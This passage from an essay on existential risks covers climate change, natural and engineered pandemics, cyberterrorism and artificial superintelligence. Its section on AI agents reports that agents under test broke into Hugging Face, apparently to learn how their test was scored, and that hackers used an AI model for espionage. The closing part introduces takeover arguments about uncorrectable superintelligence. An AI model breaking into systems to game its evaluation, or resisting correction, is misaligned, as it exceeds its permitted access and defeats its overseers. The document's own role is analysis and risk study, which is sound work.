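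The objection about emissions looks stronger now than in 2022, since current policies lead to much less warming than the hottest scenarios. But the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimates suggest, in which case even moderate emissions could cause extreme warming. Both sides can be right about neglect. Many papers use the hottest scenarios to estimate crop losses or heat deaths, but far fewer ask what hungry people and bankrupt governments would do next. Climate change in general is not neglected, since Jehn and colleagues found that it comes a close second to AI in the number of papers on global catastrophic and existential risk.

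Before *Climate Endgame* appeared, RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, described two difficulties in writing about worst cases. It is hard to tell which ones are plausible, and scientists may censor themselves. Solving one problem can worsen the other, because a scientist who speaks freely about a case that later proves impossible will find it harder to get people to listen to the next one.

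### Why global scenarios leave out collapse

Reticence also affects the scenarios on which much climate research relies. In *Global Discontinuity*, Rothman, Raskin and colleagues (2023) argue that global scenario studies suffer from "continuity bias", a habit of assuming that the future will unfold smoothly from the present. Such studies leave out both collapse and rapid change for the better. The paper defines a discontinuity as a significant shift in how societies and ecosystems work, which excludes shocks after which everything returns to its old path.

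The habit of assuming that society will hold together is newer than the field. *The Limits to Growth* allowed for great social change, and in the 1990s the Global Scenario Group described three kinds of future, in which present structures continue, society descends into barbarism, or it changes deeply for the better. But when the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios in 2000, it explicitly excluded "disaster" scenarios. Climate researchers now mostly use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about population, wealth and politics up to 2100. Some are much gloomier than others, but even in the gloomiest the average person is richer in 2100 than today. A researcher can add 4°C of warming to such a storyline and calculate how much income people lose. The calculation will not include collapse unless the researcher adds it, because the storyline assumes that society holds together.

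Rothman and colleagues offer four explanations. Some modellers assume that surprises average out in the long run. Scientists dislike speculation. Governments take part in many of the exercises, and cautious officials from many countries have to agree on the result. Finally, the usual computer models use smooth equations fitted to past data, so they cannot produce a sudden break.

The last explanation is the most convincing, because anyone can check it by looking at the equations. The other three rest on the group's experience, and Raskin was a leading member of the Global Scenario Group, whose scenarios are the only ones the paper exempts from this criticism. Rothman and colleagues also go too far when they call continuity arguably the least plausible future. It is often a good bet over ten years, though it looks much worse over a century. They concede that business and military planners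 may pay more attention to surprises.

*Global Discontinuity* proposes remedies including more varied scenario teams, new quantitative methods and perhaps a code of professional ethics to counter reticence. Dator's workshops already avoid the problem because one of his four futures must be a collapse. But his method does not produce the emissions and income figures that climate modellers need.

### On which definitions climate change is existential

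| Definition | Does climate change count? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Only in remote cases | Extreme feedbacks or a long chain of other disasters |
| Bostrom's definition | Possibly | Whether a collapse could be permanent |
| 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars | Yes | Adding up the harm over decades |
| A tenth of the world's population | Only in severe cases | Famine in several regions at once |
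| Coates's scale of deaths | Yes, at some level | How many people die |
| The Millennium Project's list of threats | If "catastrophic" | A threshold that the list does not give |
| Lost expected value | Possibly | How large a loss has to be to count |

The 10 million threshold is the easiest to meet. The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, including deaths from malaria, undernutrition and heat. At that rate, the total would reach 10 million in 40 years. The threshold has no time limit, although it suits a single event better than a slow accumulation of deaths.

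Richards and colleagues use Ord's definition of existential risk and treat societal collapse as a partial destruction of humanity's potential. But their definition of collapse includes the collapse of a single nation, which humanity would survive with most of its potential intact. A national collapse becomes existential only if it spreads worldwide and nobody recovers, and their evidence does not show that this would happen.

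Bostrom's definition is the hardest to apply. He calls moderate warming endurable, which is probably true of the warming alone. But nobody today can rule out that warming will lead to famine, war and then a permanent collapse, just as nobody could rule out disaster before the first atomic test. Climate change meets the definition if any such possibility is enough, but if the chance has to be substantial, the answer depends on estimates that vary widely. Ord, for example, puts the chance at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

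Cremer and Kemp ask how much climate change adds to the total risk, which is the better question for the warming that now seems likely. At around 2.8°C, climate change is a global catastrophe by the looser definitions and an existential risk mainly through its effect on wars, epidemics and the chances of recovery. The case for calling it an existential risk in its own right depends on much higher temperatures, or on societies being far more fragile than they look.

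## Pandemics, natural and engineered

Pandemics have happened many times, so forecasters can reason from a record, which they cannot do for warming on the scale now expected. By the usual count, influenza caused four pandemics between 1918 and 2009, or about one every thirty years. If that rate held, the chance of another in any decade would be a little under 30 per cent, and a health ministry could plan on that basis without knowing which virus to expect. Nobody can make the same estimate for a pandemic started on purpose, because as far as anyone knows there has never been one.

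Futures texts tend to treat natural and engineered pandemics as separate risks. The Millennium Project's list of threats, for example, has one entry for uncontrollable pandemics and another for a lone attacker with a weapon of mass destruction. The frequency of past natural pandemics is evidence of how likely another is, but the risk of an engineered one depends on who can get the technology and whether any of them want to kill with it, and both could change within a few years.

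The division between natural and engineered pandemics isn't strict, because human activity also helps natural diseases spread, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). The historical rate may therefore be too low for a world with more air travel. Laboratory accidents fall in between, since they require the technology but no intent to harm. Experts still disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

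### Was COVID-19 a wild card?

Before most countries had closed their schools, futurists were arguing about whether COVID-19 was a black swan. Louis Zheng, a futurist in Shanghai, suggested that nobody had predicted the virus and asked whether it was one. Journal of Futures Studies' *Neither a Black Swan Nor a Zombie Apocalypse* (2020) replied that it was not, since many specialists in emerging diseases had predicted another coronavirus. Red Team Analysis Society's *Why the COVID-19 Is Not a Black Swan Event* (2020) described an epidemic as "at worst" a wild card, and only if one accepted that its probability was low, which was debatable in its view. ASAE's *What COVID-19 Teaches About Embracing Foresight* did call COVID-19 a wild card, because people expected a pandemic but did not know when or how it would start or what it would look like.

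The warnings were certainly there, and some were quite specific:

- In 2006 the microbiologists Tyler Kokjohn and Kimbal Cooper wrote about avian flu in *The Futurist*, a magazine for the field. As AAI Foresight's *A Virus Goes Viral, Dealing with Deepfakes, and Futurism's Pioneering Women* (2020) recalls, they warned that factories would not be able to make enough vaccine if a pandemic struck soon.
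- In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a new flu virus home from China and 586,000 Americans died. Federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge, and the country could not make enough protective equipment.
- In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners held Event 201, in which an invented coronavirus killed 65 million people in eighteen months.

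Whether COVID-19 was a wild card depends on how specifically one describes it. Experts knew that a serious pandemic was likely within the next few decades, but a coronavirus that would close most of the world's schools in the spring of 2020 was very unlikely, and no method in futures studies could have predicted it. Governments needed only the general description to stockpile masks. COVID-19 best fits Markley's Type II, a probable event that experts believed in but most other people did not take seriously.

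Hindsight makes the futurists' record look better than it was. The scenario writer behind *Corona is not a Black Swan Event* remembers discussing a pandemic with an Australian bank in 2005, and I don't doubt it. But people who left pandemics out of their scenarios have less reason to write about the omission afterwards. *Some futures-thinkers called it early on the pandemic* acknowledges that many others did not, and describes a chart of threats on which infectious diseases were a small red dot near the outer edge. A fair test would also count warnings about events that never happened. As far as I know, nobody has done that for the field as a whole.

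### Why the warnings changed so little

*Our feral future* (2020) asks whether this was a failure of foresight or of implementation, given that the US government had studied the danger under two presidents. The essay quotes Rafael Ramírez of Oxford's business school, whose definition of scenarios ends with the words "and used". By that standard, an exercise that changes no budget or plan has not produced scenarios. This demanding definition makes futurists partly responsible for what their clients do with the work.

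Psychology explains some of the inaction. A blog post from the University of Otago notes that the United Nations, the World Health Organization and the World Bank had all explicitly warned governments, and that people tend to overlook rare, devastating events of this kind. Its example is a resident of Westport, a flooded town in New Zealand, who knew the area had flooded before but "thought the last one was it".

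Ziauddin Sardar has a more ambitious explanation. Years before the pandemic, he proposed that the world had entered "postnormal times", in which accelerating change produces more complexity, chaos and contradictions than existing institutions can handle. In *Postnormal Matters* (2021), a special issue of World Futures Review on the theory, Christopher Jones, Jordi Serra del Pino and Liam Mayo call COVID-19 a "perfect postnormal storm". The virus spread through a dense network of flights and supply chains (complexity), small events had enormous effects (chaos), and measures that protected people's health destroyed their jobs (contradictions).

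The most useful idea from Jones and his co-authors is "postnormal lag", which means applying old methods to a new situation and insisting that they work. New Orleans, for example, went ahead with Mardi Gras in February 2020, and the carnival started Louisiana's first wave. The mayor knew how to respond to a hurricane, but not to a virus that was already spreading around the world, and no federal agency raised concerns. Jones and his co-authors call hers "vincible ignorance", because she could have overcome it by looking beyond her own experience. People can overcome "invincible ignorance" only by questioning the worldview that hides the problem from them. Jones and his co-authors also complain that researchers had played pandemic war games for years while leaders took no notice.

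The theory describes the confusion of 2020 well, but it would fit almost any large modern crisis, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. The article also claims that people can only "navigate" postnormal events, not control or manage them, but its own examples suggest otherwise. It praises Taiwan, South Korea, Denmark and Germany, among others, for handling the early pandemic well, and they did so largely with testing, tracing and other ordinary public health tools. South Korea had improved its testing after an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, so it seems to have learned from a warning. Foresight exercises are supposed to make such learning possible without an outbreak.

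Sardar is less interested in better preparation than in what people want to return to after a pandemic. He argues that the "new normal" is the old normal with a few additions, and that the old normal was already intolerable for refugees and the very poor. His point about values is fair, but it offers little help to a hospital that needs ventilators.

### The lone-actor argument

The Millennium Project has argued for more than twenty years that technology will let one person kill on the scale of a war. The argument began in a fictional scenario, "The World Wakes Up", written in 2003 and reprinted in The Millennium Project's *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012). In it, a man who calls himself the Agent of God murders 25 million people in 2021 with a modified virus. The scenario calls such a person a SIMAD, for "single individual massively destructive". Two decades later, The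 Millennium Project's *State of the Future 20.0* forecasts that an individual acting alone will "eventually" be able to make and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Because the forecast has no date, a year without such an attack cannot disprove it.

The argument holds only if someone has access to the tools and materials, the skill to use them and the intent to kill enormous numbers of people, and if the weapon then works at that scale.

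The case that access is growing is fairly strong. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that advances in biology are reducing the cost, expertise and equipment that dangerous work requires, which could eventually put it within reach of small groups. But governments can do more about access than about the other premises, for instance by regulating suppliers, and access has grown more slowly than in the 2003 scenario.

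Researchers have tested only the skill premise in a large experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

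AI may still have helped a little. Pooling the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. The AI group also got further on most of the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory work is partly a manual skill learned by watching.

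The trial gives little reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. AI models have improved a good deal since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In other respects the trial was easier than real life, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also left out trained biologists, who need no AI to learn the basics and may matter most.

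Few people intend to wipe out humanity, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. It tried to make an anthrax weapon before it attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s. In The Millennium Project's *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies*, a Delphi study of some 50 people in late 2013, respondents thought the most likely motives were religion and the wish to redress perceived wrongs, and that insanity was less likely. Oddly, given that finding, two of the three remedies in *State of the Future 20.0* are about reducing mental illness and reaching "deranged individuals" through their families and communities.

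Stories may have shaped this picture of the attacker. *Lone Wolf Bioterrorists and the Trajectory of Apocalyptic Narratives* (Levontin, Walton and colleagues, 2017) examines novelists such as Margaret Atwood and Stephen King and considers how such fiction could influence how scientists and policymakers see the threat. The Agent of God would fit into that tradition. A lone madman is not necessarily more dangerous than a state weapons programme or a careless laboratory just because he makes a better villain.

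The Delphi panel disagreed about when, if ever, an attack could kill 100,000 people or more. Its average answer was before 2050, but half the respondents said after 2075 or never, and nobody chose a date between 2050 and 2075, so the average represents neither group's view. Asked where the weapons would come from, respondents named biotechnology and synthetic biology in 57.5 per cent of their answers and computing and communications in 12.8 per cent. The study's organisers note that a respondent's high confidence is not the same as a high probability. Past cases have been much smaller. The FBI concluded that a single government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and Aum's anthrax is not known to have harmed anyone, despite the cult's money and trained staff.

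A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the skill premise. Suppose one person in ten million would kill on this scale if they could, which is 800 people in a world of eight billion. If one person in a thousand has the necessary skill and access, the expected number with both the wish and the means is 0.8. If better tools raise that share to one in a hundred, the number is eight. This calculation assumes that wish and ability are unrelated, which may be wrong. The number would be higher if people determined to kill studied biology for that purpose, and lower if such people seldom had the patience for laboratory work.

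Even a few potential attackers could alarm a government, and the obvious response is to watch everybody. In "The World Wakes Up", some leaders want to connect computer teaching systems to security monitoring to detect intolerance early. Some Delphi respondents warned that fear of mass violence could lead to intrusive, "ultra-authoritarian" government. If such a government were permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Respondents rated monitoring purchases of critical materials among the most effective ways to detect such attackers, and it is much less likely to lead to authoritarian government than screening people's minds.

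### Could a pandemic end humanity?

The Millennium Project estimates that COVID-19 probably killed more than 15 million people, or about 0.2 per cent of humanity. That meets the threshold of 10 million deaths for a global catastrophe, but a pandemic would have to kill more than fifty times as many people to reach a tenth of the world's population. Jones and his co-authors called COVID-19 "the gravest existential threat to humanity in a century". That can only be true in a very loose sense of "existential", because the Cuban missile crisis, which could have led to nuclear war, happened in the same century.

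ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes how it might happen. The disease would have to reach almost everyone, including people in very remote places, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The closest historical case is the epidemics Europeans carried to the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90 per cent of the Indigenous population. Whole societies disappeared, but many peoples survived and have living descendants.

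This record is a weaker guide to engineered pandemics, because a designer could try to produce a pathogen that has never occurred in nature. Expert judgements of the risk accordingly range from "extremely low" to Toby Ord's 1 in 30 this century, though Ord's figure also covers a collapse without recovery. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for researchers to stop working towards one kind of synthetic organism, which they feared could harm people, animals and plants on an unprecedented scale. Nobody has made it yet, so stopping now would be far easier than defending against it later.

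Collapse would take far fewer deaths than extinction. In one scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, outbreaks disrupt food, water, power and policing, and people then die from the loss of those services. Such a collapse would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that if disease ever did contribute to extinction, it would most plausibly do so together with other disasters.

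The lone-actor argument is also harder to sustain when the outcome is extinction. Most people who commit mass murder for a religion or a grievance want some people to survive, whether fellow believers or an audience. Even Aum meant to spare its own members. An attacker might lose control of a weapon and kill far more people than intended, but that would be partly an accident, and the attacker's wishes would be a poor guide to how many people could die.

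## Cyberterrorism

Of the four hazards, cyberterrorism is the hardest to call existential. No publicly known cyberattack has killed people on a large scale, and many of those that make the news are thefts. The case for including it is that people rely on computers for electricity, water and food, and governments rely on them to control nuclear weapons, so an attack on those computers might do far more damage than the loss of the computers themselves.

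### What counts as cyberterrorism

Discussions of cyberterrorism usually start with a definition by the American computer scientist Dorothy Denning. In *Testimony before the Special Oversight Panel on Terrorism*, Denning (2000) described it as unlawful attacks, or threats of attack, on computers, networks and the information in them, made to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. The attack should also lead to violence against people or property, or at least do enough harm to cause fear. An attack that caused a plane crash, contaminated water or severe economic loss would qualify, but one that was only an expensive nuisance would not.

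An attack therefore has to pass a test of purpose and a test of harm, and most attacks fail at least one.

| Activity | Usual aim | Is it cyberterrorism in Denning's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Money | No, because it has no political or social aim |
| Espionage | Secrets | No, because a spy wants to go unnoticed |
| Hacktivism (online protest) | Publicity for a cause | Rarely, because it does too little harm |
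| State cyberwar | Military or political advantage | Sometimes, if it aims to intimidate |

Cyberwar by states is hard to classify because Denning's definition does not exclude governments. Warnings have long mixed cyberwar with cyberterrorism. A report by the Congressional Research Service (2000), which advises the US Congress, listed countries said to have some cyberwarfare capability and then discussed media warnings about terrorists waiting to bring down American power grids. The service's definition of cyberterrorism, quoted by The IT Law Wiki, is narrower than Denning's and covers only "sub-national groups or clandestine agents", so it would exclude an army's open attack on a neighbouring country's power supply.

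Sommer and Brown (2011), in *Reducing Systemic Cybersecurity Risk*, complain that people use "attack" for anything from a failed log-in to a long and stealthy operation, and that counting these together produces grossly misleading statistics. They also object to the idea that cyber-espionage is almost cyberwar. They regard it as a method of spying, whereas a true cyberwar would have the characteristics of an ordinary war but take place only in cyberspace. Victims may not know which of these they are facing, because attackers usually work through other people's computers. For example, hospital staff cannot tell from the loss of their records whether the attacker wants money, secrets or a change of government.

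### Where futurists put it

The Millennium Project spreads its coverage of cyberterrorism across several of its 15 Global Challenges. *Global Challenge 10*, on peace and conflict, distinguishes cyberwarfare, which attacks computers and command systems, from information warfare, which manipulates people's beliefs so that they act against their own interests. It proposes a new treaty on cyberwarfare alongside the four Geneva Conventions, and a separate United Nations convention on information warfare. It also asks how large a cyberattack would have to be to trigger NATO's promise of mutual defence. These questions concern how states should behave rather than whether humanity will survive.

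The Millennium Project's *Global Challenge 12* classifies cybercrime under organised crime. It estimates that cybercrime cost 8 trillion dollars in 2023 and forecasts a cost of 10.5 trillion a year by 2025. By that forecast, cybercrime would pass the 10 trillion dollar threshold for a global catastrophe every year. The figures are doubtful, however. The same page puts the income of all transnational organised crime at 3 to 7 per cent of world output, or about 3.3 to 7.7 trillion dollars, then suggests it could be closer to 10 trillion. Even the highest of these figures is below the forecast cost of cybercrime alone. Victims can lose more than criminals gain, but the gap is hard to explain.

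Sommer and Brown wrote for the futures programme of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as part of a project on "future global shocks". They asked whether a cyber event could be as devastating as a large pandemic or the banking crisis of 2007 to 2010, and concluded that very few single events could. Their two examples of possible exceptions were a successful attack on one of the internet's basic technical protocols and a natural event, a huge solar flare that destroyed satellites and telephone equipment.

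The OECD returned to the subject in 2024 with *Mapping emerging critical risks* (Polchar and Santamaria, 2024), whose abstract names cyberattacks and the misuse of AI among emerging threats. *The Risk Landscape Chart*, a World Academy of Art and Science comparison of several dozen reports and books on global risks, nevertheless lists cyberwar, AI and digital rights as missing from the paper's 13 emerging critical risks. Cyberwar may have no entry of its own among the 13. Leaving it out would make some sense in a study of emerging risks, since governments have worried about cyberattacks since the 1990s.

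Cyber threats rank high in surveys of insurers and companies, and the *UN Global Risk Report* lists "cybersecurity breakdown". But they are missing from the main entries in the World Academy's chart for two recent catastrophe reports, by RAND and the Global Challenges Foundation. Futurists who write about cyberattacks often have more ordinary aims. The Atlantic Council's *Alternate Cybersecurity Futures* (2019) recommends scenarios because so much security work only reacts to the last attack.

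### Dependence on networks

The argument that a cyberattack could be existential assumes that people depend on networked systems to stay alive. An attack would have to disable those systems across much of the world at about the same time, and civilisation would have to be unable to recover. In another version of the argument, the attack leads to the use of nuclear weapons, and a long breakdown is not necessary.

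Dependence is the easiest premise to accept, though people dispute its extent. Scott Borg, an economist who models cyberattacks, told the trade magazine Datamation that a long failure of a large regional power grid would undermine 72 per cent of economic productivity. He compared the danger to the advent of nuclear weapons. James Lewis, a former US official, took the opposite view in a 2002 report quoted in *Cyber-terrorism* (Jarmon, 2011). He found it far-fetched that hackers would cripple a nation, because engineers restore services faster than early analysts of the subject expected.

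The record so far is closer to Lewis's view. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within hours. British hospitals and the shipping company Maersk also resumed work after cyberattacks in 2017. OpenText, a software company, reports that the WannaCry attack led the hospitals to cancel more than 19,000 appointments and that the NotPetya attack cost Maersk up to 300 million dollars.

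Deaths are harder to count. Denning knew of no attack before May 2000 that had injured anyone, and in 2012 the security scholar Peter Singer counted no one hurt or killed by cyberterrorism. People have since died in connection with cyberattacks. In 2024, for example, criminals disabled a laboratory that tested blood for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later found that the wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. The attackers wanted money, so this was not cyberterrorism in Denning's sense, but it suggests that such attacks kill mostly by delaying something a person urgently needs. A very long delay to food or clean water could kill many more people.

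### Failure everywhere at once

A country that loses electricity can usually get help from its neighbours, so a global disaster would require many countries to fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a common-mode failure, one weakness disables several services under similar conditions. In a cascade, a problem in one service causes problems in another, as when a power cut stops the pumps that supply a city's water. Simultaneous failures do not prove that a cascade occurred.

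Shared weaknesses can make an unlikely disaster much more likely. Suppose five national grids each have a one in ten chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five grids fail is one in 100,000. If all five use the same faulty software, that chance could be close to one in ten.

Large common-mode failures have happened. WannaCry infected about 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and closing shops, without any attacker. But both failures affected a small share of the world's computers, and most organisations recovered within days. Sommer and Brown explain that a longer attack would be difficult because defenders study each attack and repair the weakness behind it, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones. Systems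 not connected to the internet are safe from most such attacks, although careless managers and disloyal staff can still expose them.

### Who would do it?

Denning separated the vulnerability of the targets from the capability and motives of possible attackers. She had little doubt that the targets were vulnerable. In a 1997 exercise, US government teams found weaknesses in the power grid and the emergency telephone system that an adversary could have exploited, though they did not attack either. She was less worried about the attackers, because many hackers had the skill to do serious damage but no wish to, and terrorists who wanted mass violence seemed to lack the skill or interest to do it by computer. She thought a truck bomb was a much greater threat than cyberterrorism.

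In 1999, a research group at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey estimated that a terrorist group starting from nothing would need six to ten years to reach the most advanced level of cyberattack capability. Of the five kinds of group it studied, only religious ones seemed likely to want the most damaging kind of attack. More than 25 years later, there is still no known case of terrorists causing mass deaths with a cyberattack. They may have found bombs and guns easier to use, as Denning expected.

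Aum Shinrikyo again comes closest to an exception. In March 2000 the Tokyo police reported that the cult had developed the software they used to track 150 police vehicles, including unmarked cars, and had already received secret data on 115 of them. Aum had also written software for at least 80 companies and ten government agencies, often as a subcontractor, so many customers did not know the cult had written their software. Denning pointed out that the cult could have hidden malicious code in these programs, but she did not report that it had. The cult wanted to kill nearly everyone and had both programming skill and access to important systems, but its deadliest known attack used nerve gas.

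Governments have more skill than terrorists but less reason to disable the whole world's infrastructure. Sommer and Brown note that the effects of a cyberattack are hard to predict and may spread to the attacker's own country or its allies. They doubt a true cyberwar will ever happen, mainly because a state willing to fight has no strategic reason to use only one kind of weapon.

### Would anyone restore the power?

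Even a worldwide blackout would be existential only if it led to something permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about infrastructure in general, and adds that failure to recover within a limited period does not show that recovery is impossible. A year without power might kill most of a city's residents, but engineers could still reconnect the city in the second year.

Food is probably the most serious problem. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, estimates how far harvests would fall if damage to electrical grids deprived farmers of machinery, fertilisers and pesticides. It lists cyberattacks as a possible cause, along with solar storms, pandemics and nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere. *Catastrophic risks to food*, by ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after disasters, estimates that staple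 food production would fall by up to 48 per cent if industrial output collapsed completely. Losses on that scale could easily kill more than a tenth of humanity.

But Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, conclude that farming without industry could feed everyone several times over. Their study is compatible with the one by Moersdorf and colleagues, which Denkenberger also worked on, because it estimates how people could respond to the losses that Moersdorf and colleagues estimate. The result depends on people learning new methods and sharing land and seed quickly, possibly without telephones. Even if they did this badly, some regions would probably have enough food to rebuild.

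A cyberattack would also be easier to recover from than most other causes of such a blackout. It usually leaves the machinery intact, so engineers can reinstall clean software and restart it. Software can also damage machines, as the Stuxnet program did at an Iranian nuclear site, but that was a carefully researched attack on a specific target. Doing the same to power stations on every continent would be a far larger task.

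Cyberattacks may add more to existential risk by making other disasters worse. Sommer and Brown stress that working networks are essential for recovering from most large catastrophes, and that they could overload and crash when people need them most. During a severe pandemic, for instance, an attack on hospitals or food distributors could do much more harm than in an ordinary year.

### Hackers and nuclear weapons

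A cyberattack could lead to nuclear war without causing a permanent blackout. Borja and Ramana (2018) warn in *The argument from cyberspace for eliminating nuclear weapons* that hackers might compromise the computers that control the weapons or those that inform officials of an impending attack. False information seems the more plausible danger, because the hacker would only have to mislead people who already have the authority to launch.

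Global Security Review's *Hacking the Apocalypse* argues that a government could mistake a limited attack on its nuclear control systems for an attempt to destroy its ability to strike back. It might then launch while it still could, even if the intruder was only a spy looking for information. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge adds that there are also significant risks in the systems connected to nuclear weapons and their command systems. Matthijs Maas, Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke describe six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear command could make escalation more likely.

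The danger of false information has some historical support. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. Hacking did not cause the alarm, but a hacker might be able to create a similar one and perhaps interfere with the checks as well. No hacker is publicly known to have brought a country close to launching missiles.

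The strongest argument for counting cyberterrorism as an existential risk is that an attack could trigger all-out nuclear war, which Bostrom already counts as one. But most lists would classify the result as nuclear war, with the cyberattack only as its trigger. Keeping fewer nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch would reduce the risk of a war started by hackers, faulty computers or frightened presidents.

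### Break-ins by AI agents

Denning had human attackers in mind. In two recent cases, neither of which fits her definition, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did much or all of the work.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. People chose the targets, and the AI did most of the work. The hackers wanted secrets and had nothing to gain by frightening the public, so the campaign was espionage rather than cyberterrorism, regardless of how much of it the AI carried out.

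The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is harder to classify. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents had no political aim and were not trying to intimidate anyone, so this was not cyberterrorism. They were looking for information, but no government had sent them to spy. "Cybercrime" is the closest term, although apparently no person intended the crime.

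Denning's definition rightly excludes both cases, since police would waste a lot of time if they treated every intrusion as terrorism. For estimating the chance of a catastrophe, though, purpose matters less than harm. Neither incident provides much evidence about harm on that scale, because neither is known to have killed anyone or caused a long failure of essential services.

AI weakens the reassuring part of Denning's argument, that no one has both the skill and the motive for cyberterrorism. It could supply the skill to a group that already has the motive, and at Hugging Face it did damage without anyone having a motive. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous cyberweapons built for armed forces are a credible path to catastrophe. If an army lost control of one, the damage would be a military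 accident, and calling it terrorism would mislead investigators about who was responsible.

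## Artificial superintelligence

Superintelligence raises the worry that people might build a machine too capable for anyone to stop. This goes beyond the risk of an army losing control of a cyberweapon, which could happen even if the weapon were much less intelligent than the people who built it. Superintelligence is the only one of the four hazards that does not exist yet, so researchers have no past cases to study. They rely on arguments, the behaviour of weaker systems and the opinions of experts, some of whom run the companies trying to build it.

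### What the terms mean

By most definitions, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) does most intellectual work about as well as a person, and a superintelligence does practically all of it far better. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) also requires an AGI to be able to edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems. The project uses "narrow AI" for everything from a program that diagnoses cancer to a chatbot that writes reports. It defines superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of people and developed goals that they neither understand nor control.

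By that last definition, a superintelligence cannot be controlled, whereas Bostrom thinks engineers might or might not manage to build one that does what people tell it. Defining superintelligence by comparison with human ability is more useful for judging the risk, because it leaves open whether people could control it.

The project's use of "AGI" has also changed. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, its chief executive, Jerome Glenn (2026), divides AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses people on a variety of tasks, and Glenn notes that some think it has arrived. Mid AGI, which could come in two to five years, rewrites its own code and keeps improving itself. Later AGI is the transition to superintelligence. An early AGI system might not have counted as AGI in 2023, because it need not be able to edit its own code. People can therefore disagree about whether AGI exists even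 if they have the same view of what today's systems do.

### From Good to the three stages

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the fear of machines taking over from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In the mid-1960s I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing, explained how a takeover might happen quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than they could. That machine could design a better one still, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion".

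Whether the explosion happens depends on whether each generation of machines is easier or harder to design than the last. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to design. If each later generation takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten generations take about four and a half years, and the total never reaches five years, however many generations follow. If each takes 20 per cent longer, because the easy improvements come first, ten generations take about 26 years. Good's argument shows that machines could improve themselves, but not which case is closer to the truth.

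In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called the result a singularity, because he thought existing ways of understanding the world would fail beyond it. A futurist who accepts this view can hardly write a scenario for the decades after the singularity.

Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his 2002 ranking of sudden extinction risks, just ahead of an engineered virus. He meant the order only as a starting point for discussion. Futurists were slower to treat AI as a threat to survival. In their 2011 megacrisis scenarios, Halal and Marien mentioned AI only as a help. Ten years later, Halal and Dator signed the Millennium Project's open letter warning the United Nations about AI. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, also signed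 it.

The project divides AI into three stages: narrow, general and super. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn argues that the initial conditions of AGI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. If that is right, governments should regulate AGI before it arrives, because they may not be able to do much about superintelligence afterwards.

### The argument for existential risk

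The usual argument has three premises: people can build a superintelligence, it may pursue aims they did not intend, and they could not then correct it.

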